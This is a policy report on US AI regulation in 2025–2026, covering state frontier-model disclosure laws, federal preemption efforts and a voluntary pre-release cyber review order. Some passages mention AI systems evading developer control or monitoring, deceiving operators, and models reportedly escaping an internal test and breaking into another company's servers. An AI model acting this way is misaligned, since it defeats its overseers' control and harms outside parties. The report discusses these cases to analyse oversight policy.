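Supporters of a single national standard argue that AI products cross state lines and that companies cannot reasonably follow fifty sets of rules. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty different regimes. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* points to more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states.

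Most of those bills did not become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many of these laws deal with separate subjects, such as election advertising, and a company can usually obey them all, though tracking different rules costs money.

Two business lobbies published estimates of the cost of state AI laws during the campaign over the defense bill. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, used an economic model to extend another group's study of Colorado's AI discrimination law to the whole country. The Colorado law had not yet taken effect. They estimated that the country would lose 92,000 jobs because small businesses would invest in AI more slowly. If the law also cut productivity as much as the Colorado study projected, the country could lose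 up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in economic output by 2030. The lost output would be about 0.15 percent of the total expected for that year.

The Chamber's model, however, applies Colorado's requirements in every state, so its figures measure the cost of strict rules rather than the cost of rules that differ from state to state. A federal law with the same requirements would be just as expensive.

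CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) has a larger number and a weaker method. Its estimate for 2026 to 2035 has two parts:

- **Cheaper federal contracts, $39 billion.** The trade group assumed that uniform rules would raise AI use among professional contractors by 20 percent. Since it found that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive, it took 20 percent of 15 percent, or 3 percent, of $1.3 trillion in contracts.
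- **Higher tax receipts, $561 billion.** It took a forecast by Penn Wharton, a university budget research group, that AI will raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035. It then counted 17.3 percent of each year's gain as federal revenue.

The second calculation attributes the entire economic benefit of AI to preemption, as if Americans would gain nothing from the technology while state laws remained in force. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, the lost revenue would be $56 billion. The trade group does not estimate the actual fraction.

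A study of a single rule can be more informative. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* describes one such study, an official assessment for which California hired economists to estimate the cost of new privacy requirements, including a right to opt out of automated decisions. But neither that assessment nor the lobbies' estimates cover the cost of a disclosure law for frontier developers, which would apply to a few rich companies.

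Crenshaw and Richards also argue that a company operating nationwide must in effect follow the strictest state's rules. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint about fifty regimes, because such a company needs only one set of practices. It does raise a fair democratic objection, since Californians would be setting rules for people in Ohio, who have no vote in California.

### Losing the only rules in force

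Opponents of the moratorium pointed out that the House version would have suspended state AI laws for ten years without putting any federal standard in their place. The Congressional Progressive Caucus warned of an "unnecessary regulatory vacuum". This was somewhat exaggerated, because federal law and state criminal penalties would still have applied. But it was close to the truth for frontier developers, because Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty in January and a state disclosure law was the most likely replacement.

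A person can want one national standard and still oppose a moratorium. Amodei took roughly this position when he defended California's disclosure law, and Blackburn took it on children's safety. Even Crenshaw and Richards wrote that states should keep enforcing their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws. The disagreement was over whether Congress should have to write federal rules before it suspends the state ones.

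A ten-year pause on state AI laws would have removed much of the pressure on Congress to write a federal one, though supporters could say it would give Congress time to write a careful law before the states' rules became hard to change. A company facing several state laws has good reason to accept a federal law that replaces them. Under a pause, it would have been accepting federal duties in return for an exemption it already had. The state laws survived, so in 2026 sponsors of federal AI bills could offer companies preemption in exchange for binding federal duties.

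## State disclosure laws and the executive order against them

The Senate's vote in July 2025 left states free to write new AI laws, and three passed laws on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *California's SB 53*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, calls the law the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and reports that Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to challenge and discourage state AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) eight days later, and Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026.

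### From voluntary practice to legal duty

The leading developers already published safety frameworks and system cards in 2025, but no American AI law required them to do so or to follow what they had written. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges the practice in its opening findings, but states that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

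Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then comply with it. If the developer violates the framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a report, which can be a system card, that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

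The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It covers incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. California thus included loss of control in its law less than four months after Commerce Secretary Lutnick left it off his list of risks.

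The company must describe its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its security for model weights and seven other subjects in its framework. State officials do not choose the tests or decide how much danger is acceptable, so a weak framework could satisfy the law. The company can also loosen the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cynical company therefore has a reason to promise little, but customers and journalists can compare its published framework with those of its competitors.

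### The three laws compared

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Governor Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to change it, and she signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaces the original article with one that closely follows California's law.

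Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the law goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
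|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus the audit report with redactions |
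| Summaries of risk from the company's own use of its models | To the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | To the state emergency management agency, normally every three months |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
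| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |

All three states use the computing threshold from Biden's reporting requirement, but they also count the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. This makes it harder for a company to stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

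Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue have lighter duties. They must report serious incidents, tell the truth about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. But the penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law, yet the attorney general could not collect these penalties from it.

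The penalties are small for the companies that face them. A company with $7 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's level in October 2025, takes in $1 million every 75 minutes. Repeated violations could cost more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the state laws do not clearly cap penalties for a continuing violation by the day, so an attorney general might pursue several at once. Bad publicity is probably still the stronger deterrent.

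New York's requirements can expand without another vote in the legislature, because the new office may write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power to add duties. Large developers pay the New York office's running costs.

The Illinois audit is the largest addition to California's model. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text Pritzker signed, bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and bars the company from making payment depend on the result. The company must show the auditor unredacted documents and publish the findings within 30 days of receiving them. The audit covers compliance with the law, including whether the company follows its own framework, so an auditor could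 approve a company that follows a poor one.

California had considered audits too. A bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement before the final vote. Illinois will require audits two years earlier than California would have.

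### What officials would learn

If a model had failed a biological weapons test a month before its release, officials might not have learned of it under the unfinished federal rule until almost two months after the release. The state law SB 53 requires a large developer that ran the test as part of its framework to publish a summary of the result by the day of release.

The public might still learn of the danger the same day it gets the model. The company may also redact the summary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it generally has to describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years. Officials could learn of the danger earlier, from the quarterly summaries, if employees were already using the model inside the company.

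The duty to report incidents is narrow. A critical safety incident normally involves death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. For example, if nobody was hurt when Anthropic's test model submitted visa applications, and the model had not deceived Anthropic to escape its controls, California's reporting deadline would not have applied. For the same reasons, it would probably not apply to most of the loss-of-control incidents that developers have disclosed.

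The states also do not require companies to disclose some of what Biden wanted, including planned training runs, the location of computing clusters and who holds the model weights. But California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services can forward the incident reports they do collect to federal officials, and the other two states allow similar transfers. The federal government would then depend on state officials to decide what to pass on.

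### No state can block a dangerous model

The original RAISE Act would have banned developers from releasing a model they had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. But the ban relied on the developer's own finding, so a company could have avoided it by judging the risk reasonable.

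The amendment removed the ban without replacing it. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair complaint about a standard like "unreasonable risk", but she could have asked for a clearer ban.

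New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The company must give its name, addresses, owners and contact people. The requirement works as a registration rather than a license, because officials cannot refuse a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

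A company's own framework can create a limited restriction. If the company promises not to release a model that fails a certain test and then releases one anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty. The laws do not let the attorney general halt the release, and the company can rewrite its promise before releasing the model.

Enforcement can hardly have gone far yet, because only California's law was in force in December 2026, so only its attorney general could have brought a case under any of the three laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual figures on critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027. It must anonymize and combine them, so outsiders may not be able to tell which company had an incident or whether officials responded well.

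### Executive Order 14365

In his December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, especially for startups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. He also accused states of forcing developers to build ideological bias into models. His only specific example was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems. He wanted his administration to act against the most onerous state laws until Congress passed a "minimally burdensome national standard".

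The order attacks state laws in several ways:

- **Lawsuits:** The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court. In its commentary on the order, LawAI notes that the task force may use any legal ground the department can find.
- **A list of "onerous" laws:** The commerce secretary had to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that names those in conflict with federal policy and refers some to the task force.
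- **Broadband money:** Commerce had to announce that states on the list could not get "non-deployment" funds from the BEAD broadband program, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. A state with an offending law might keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce that law while the money lasted.
- **A federal disclosure standard:** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, had to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
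- **Consumer protection law:** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress. He told them not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reform), or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed law, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous.

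The order could reach disclosure laws for frontier developers, though they were not its main target. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 was the obvious candidate. Some of his allies wanted to spare such laws. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the order, wrote that a federal framework should distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

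### What the agencies carried out

According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, only the Justice Department met its deadline under the executive order, and as of June the Commerce Department had published neither its list nor the broadband notice.

| Step | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce list of onerous laws | 11 March 2026 | Not published by June |
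| Commerce notice on broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Not published by June |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Draft put out for comment on 1 July |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Deadline could not start to run without the list |
| Proposed law for Congress | No deadline | White House published a framework on 20 March |

The missing list delayed much of the rest of the order, because without it Commerce could not say which states were ineligible for broadband money and the FCC had no deadline to meet. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, lists the order, the March framework and the FTC's proposed statement as the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws, but mentions no Commerce list or FCC standard. This is weak evidence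 that neither had appeared by then, though a list of condemned state laws would have been hard to overlook.

In the March framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework was a set of recommendations and changed no state's law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

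Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the delays were raising doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through. The delays may equally reflect the difficulty of the task, since to publish a list, Commerce would have had to decide whether to condemn laws in Republican states such as Tennessee, where senators and governors had already defended their own rules.

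### Colorado's retreat

Colorado was the clearest test of the administration's strategy because its 2024 AI act was the only state law that Trump singled out. Broadband Breakfast reports that xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act. On 14 May 2026, before a court had ruled on either suit, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

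The administration therefore saw a law it disliked weakened without having to prove the law illegal, but this also left it with no precedent to use against other states.

The lawsuits were only one of several causes of the result. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed its start once, to 30 June 2026. Businesses had campaigned against it throughout. With the start date six weeks away, lawmakers would have been under pressure to rewrite it even if nobody had sued. The suits probably made a weaker replacement more attractive, since the state would otherwise have had to pay to defend a law that its governor doubted.

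Colorado's experience is also an imperfect guide to what will happen to SB 53. Its 2024 act put duties on ordinary businesses that use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it had opponents all over the state. SB 53's penalties apply to a few very large AI companies, and one of them, Anthropic, had supported the bill.

### Can Washington displace state law without Congress?

Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, wrote four days after the order that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He is right, because a president's preference for light regulation does not preempt state laws.

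The government can reasonably reply that Trump told his lawyers to ask judges to void state laws, rather than voiding any himself, and that this needs no new authority from Congress. A court can also strike down a state law as unconstitutional even if Congress has never legislated on the subject. Butler's argument shows that the order cannot cancel SB 53, but the Justice Department could still win a lawsuit against the law, so the grounds for such a suit need separate examination.

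The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade excessively. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The justices refused to strike down a law merely because it had large effects elsewhere. SB 53 treats companies from every state alike, and many of the largest AI developers are based in California. The government could still argue that the law burdens trade excessively, but the burden is light because most of these companies already publish the documents it requires.

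**The free speech argument** is stronger against disclosure laws. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have generally let states make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, but they give businesses much more protection from having to state opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled against parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A developer could compare its framework to those reports, because deciding which risks count as catastrophic takes judgment. The date and description of an incident are much more like ordinary facts. A court that found a First Amendment problem would therefore be more likely to strike down part of SB 53 than all of it, and the legislature provided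 that the rest should survive.

The federal government has no safety rules for frontier models that a state law could contradict, so the FTC tried to use its general ban on deceptive practices instead. On 1 July, it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. Colorado had already replaced its law.

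In comments on 31 July, EPIC responded that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". This is a little too broad, because a state law that forced companies to deceive customers could conflict with the Federal Trade Commission Act itself, whether or not the commission has any separate power to preempt. But a policy statement only gives the agency's view of the law, and after *Loper Bright* judges need not defer to it. The commission would have to show an actual conflict. Its theory hardly applies to SB 53, which requires companies to publish test results and forbids misleading statements about risk, but does not require anyone to deceive.

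The FCC would need a statute that lets it regulate AI models before it could set a federal disclosure standard for them, and its main statute covers communications by wire and radio. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out the commission's attempt to bar states from making their own net neutrality rules, because the commission had not shown that Congress gave it that authority. An AI disclosure standard would face the same objection, and AI models are much further than internet service from the commission's usual work.

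The government's best argument for the order's condition on broadband funding is that Congress gave Commerce a role in approving how states use BEAD funds. The order cites that part of the statute and limits the condition to money that is not for building networks. But the statute does not mention AI laws, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar condition five months earlier. That vote did not prohibit anything, so it does not by itself put the president's power at its "lowest ebb," but it does make it hard to argue that Congress silently agreed. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities on his own authority.

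The administration thus has a plausible case against parts of some state laws but a weak one against disclosure laws as a group. Broadband Breakfast's November article left open whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

### Legal effect and deterrent effect

The order did not repeal SB 53, the RAISE Act or any other state law, but it could still have discouraged legislators from passing new ones. Legislators considering an AI bill in early 2026 had to weigh the cost of a federal lawsuit and the possible loss of broadband money. Commerce had not published its list, so they could not know which bills were safe, and that uncertainty might have deterred even mild ones.

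States kept passing AI laws despite federal pressure. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 29 states that had enacted AI laws by mid-2026. It suggests that the pressure may have reduced the number of states passing such laws without greatly reducing the number of laws.

The pressure may have changed the content of state bills more than their number. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that legislators had moved from broad bills to more targeted ones, for example on how chatbots treat children. But governors of large Democratic states had their own reasons to keep AI companies, apart from any pressure from Trump. Governors had vetoed or derailed many of the broader bills because they thought them too hard on the industry, and in 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier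 and stricter frontier safety bill.

New York's amendment shows how hard these causes are to separate. Hochul accepted a weaker law within days of the order, which looks like deterrence. But she had to act on the bill before the end of the year anyway, she said she objected to vague drafting, and the amendments brought the law close to one that Trump's allies also disliked. She also could have vetoed the bill if she was mainly afraid of the Justice Department.

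Illinois is the best evidence that the order failed to deter this kind of law. Its legislature passed an audit requirement stricter than anything in California or New York while the task force was operating, and Pritzker signed it less than two months after Colorado's retreat. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also adopted whistleblower protections much like California's, which New York's law lacks. The order's threat seems to have worked best where a law already had powerful local opponents.

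After the November elections, the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised AI companies to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general and to check that any voluntary commitments match their obligations under state law and what they tell regulators. The September accord with Trump carries no legal penalty. But a large developer that misleads the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, including when it describes its voluntary commitments, can be sued in California now and in New York and Illinois from January.

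## The June 2026 order on voluntary review of new models

While federal agencies were missing their deadlines under Trump's order against state AI laws, the White House began planning a federal review of new frontier models. Trump signed the resulting Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to let the government examine certain models before release. Sixteen months earlier, he had ended a legal duty to report on such models. The administration changed its mind largely because of a developer's disclosure about its own product.

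### What Anthropic disclosed in April

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications by itself. The company decided against a general release. It gave the model to the US government and to about 50 organizations in Project Glasswing, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar.

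Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) singles out this announcement as a reason the White House came to support some safety measures. By late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president, was meeting technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos and other advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

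Six months earlier, Sacks had called Anthropic's warnings a lobbying strategy. This warning was harder to dismiss, because Anthropic was turning away customers and officials had the model and could test the claim themselves. There was also evidence of the danger from outside Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute.

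Officials first handled the problem case by case. When Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organizations access, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power. Kahn calls this an "ad hoc licensing process" for a single model and notes that officials scrutinized OpenAI's plans to widen access to GPT-5.5 less closely. Anthropic had no published rule to consult and no obvious way to appeal, which is a good argument for some formal process even if officials were right about the danger.

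The reported plans for the review process differed. Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, reported on 7 May that the White House had worked on several draft orders. Under one plan that Axios described, the Pentagon would test models used by federal, state and local governments. Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) relays another plan, which officials had outlined to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for the government to review new models in general.

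Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested a system like the one for new drugs, which manufacturers cannot sell without federal approval. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department wanted its testing center, CAISI, to keep leading the testing of models, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over. Kahn points out that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have the classified information or the advanced hacking skills that such tests require.

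### The canceled signing

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

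Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in late March but attended briefings on the order that week, where he reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting could become licensing in practice and slow down new models, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

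Semafor attributes the lobbyists' success partly to sympathetic staff in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council. About a week earlier, the council's director had suggested an approval process like the one for drugs, so the council itself was divided.

The industry was divided too. Anthropic and OpenAI favored the order. They were already showing their models to the government, so a voluntary process would probably have changed little for them. Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies were developing competing models, had an interest in avoiding delays.

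Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* relays a more trivial explanation from Politico, that several chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies. Their absence may have made the event easier to cancel, but it does not explain why Trump complained about the order's contents.

Some of Trump's supporters wanted him to go further. Days before the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies urged him to require tests of powerful models before release. The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters favored such tests and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute has a stake in the result, but the poll gave Trump reason to doubt that his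 voters shared Sacks's view.

### What the draft contained

Gizmodo published a leaked copy of the draft, which is useful because press accounts of it differ on three points:

- **Whether review was mandatory.** The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory review in the draft that Trump rejected, and ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* suggested that developers "could be forced" to hand models over. The leaked draft calls the process voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing.
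- **How long it would last.** SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that companies would submit models "at least 90 days" before release. The draft has "up to 90 days", which makes 90 the maximum.
- **When the period would end.** Many accounts counted the days back from a model's public release. The draft counted them back from its release to "other trusted partners", which could come well before the public got it.

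Some reporters may have been describing earlier drafts. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. But the leaked copy is very probably the draft that Trump refused to sign on 21 May, because the order he signed on 2 June matches it almost word for word.

The only important change was cutting the review period from 90 days to 30. Trump also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, a small gain for the Commerce Department in its contest with the intelligence agencies.

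The shorter period does address one practical objection. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, had pointed out that companies recently released six frontier models within three months. At that rate, officials would have been reviewing about six models at any time if each review took the full 90 days, compared with about two under a 30-day limit.

The change did not address Sacks's fear that a voluntary process might become mandatory. The clause against licensing was already in the draft, and it was unchanged in the order Trump signed. Either the length of the review had been Trump's main concern, or the officials who wanted the order, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, persuaded him in the intervening twelve days. He signed it in private, without the executives.

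### The signed text

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) opens with praise for the administration's record of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. Much of what follows concerns the government's own computer systems, which agencies must protect better against AI-assisted attacks. The parts that matter most to developers work as follows:

- **Designation:** Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of military networks, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask about a model that is still in development.
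- **Government access:** The developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The arrangement must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.
- **Trusted partners:** The developer and the government together choose who gets early access. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, strengthen their defenses first.
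- **Clearinghouse:** The Treasury Department sets up a body that works with companies to find software vulnerabilities, check them and distribute repairs.
- **No licensing:** Nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

A company planning to give its partners a new model on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September, or from 3 July if Trump had kept the 90-day period. The public would usually have to wait until some time after 1 October, so the practical delay can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Fenwick adds that the federal government is a major customer of many AI developers, which gives them a reason to cooperate that is not in the order.

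The clearinghouse started work first. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it was already receiving reports of vulnerabilities from several industries, but did not name the participating companies. The program depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. That protection lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. A senior official said at the launch that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget.

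Trump cited no statute as the basis for the voluntary review, and only a compulsory review would need one. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute, so the order's clause against licensing gave up very little power.

### The 2023 duty and the 2026 review

| | Biden's reporting duty | Trump's review |
|---|---|---|
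| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, including planned training | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold |
| What the government gets | Written information on training plans, security of the weights and red-team results | Access to the model itself |
| Dangers in view | Biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence through software tools, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
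| Compulsion | Willful refusal could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison | None |
| Publicity | Public rules, confidential answers | Public order, classified threshold, unpublished framework |
| If a test goes badly | The company had to report the result, but officials could not stop the release | The order has no provision |

The 2026 review improves on the old duty by letting officials run their own tests. Under Biden's order, they would have read a company's account of tests that the company had chosen and run. The NSA also probably knows more about hacking than any other agency that might have had the job. A threshold based on abilities also covers dangerous models trained with too little computing power to meet Biden's threshold.

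But none of this can happen unless a developer comes forward, because officials cannot test the abilities of a model they have never seen, and no company has to tell them that it is training one. According to the Congressional Research Service, a dangerous model could also be missed if the definition is too narrow or the review is too short. The Service also warns that a government collection of sensitive details about frontier models would attract hackers.

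Biden's order required a company to report when its model failed a biological weapons test. Under Trump's order, such a model would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI could still test it for biological risks if the company had signed one of CAISI's separate voluntary agreements.

The final order also does not specify what should happen after a bad result. Mitchell had reported the day before the planned signing that the draft would leave this question for later. If a company refused to wait, officials would again have to rely on some other law.

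### Misuse and misalignment

Trump's order is about misuse, in which people use a model to do harm. He told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, and said the policy's purpose was to protect systems against "external threats". The order does not mention misalignment, in which the model's own goals are the problem.

The two overlap, because a model that can break into a company's network for a criminal could also do so on its own initiative. The NSA's tests would detect the ability in either case. But the tests measure how well a model can attack, and a developer worried about misalignment also needs to know whether it would attack without being told to or hide what it was doing, since even a model that is mediocre at hacking could deceive its operators.

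The review takes place shortly before release, so it also comes too late to prevent accidents during development. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers can bring in models that are still under development, but only to ask whether they meet the definition.

The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, to AI security. Trump did address safety in his 5 June memorandum on AI in national security, which requires that systems adopted by defense and intelligence agencies be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This protects the government as a customer but does not require developers to show that the models they sell to everyone else are controllable.

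Officials may have added tests for misalignment to the framework they wrote over the summer. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites an assessment that the leaked parts do not seem to address many core concerns about AI safety. Outsiders cannot check this because the government has not released the framework.

### The unpublished framework

Trump had given agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary process. On 3 August, a White House official announced that they had met the deadline, but would not describe the framework. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself, which many observers had expected to read. The official said the fact that it is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

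Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, but Semafor reported that they had not seen the details of the finished version before officials presented it to companies on 4 August. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies not invited to the meeting remained uninformed about the framework.

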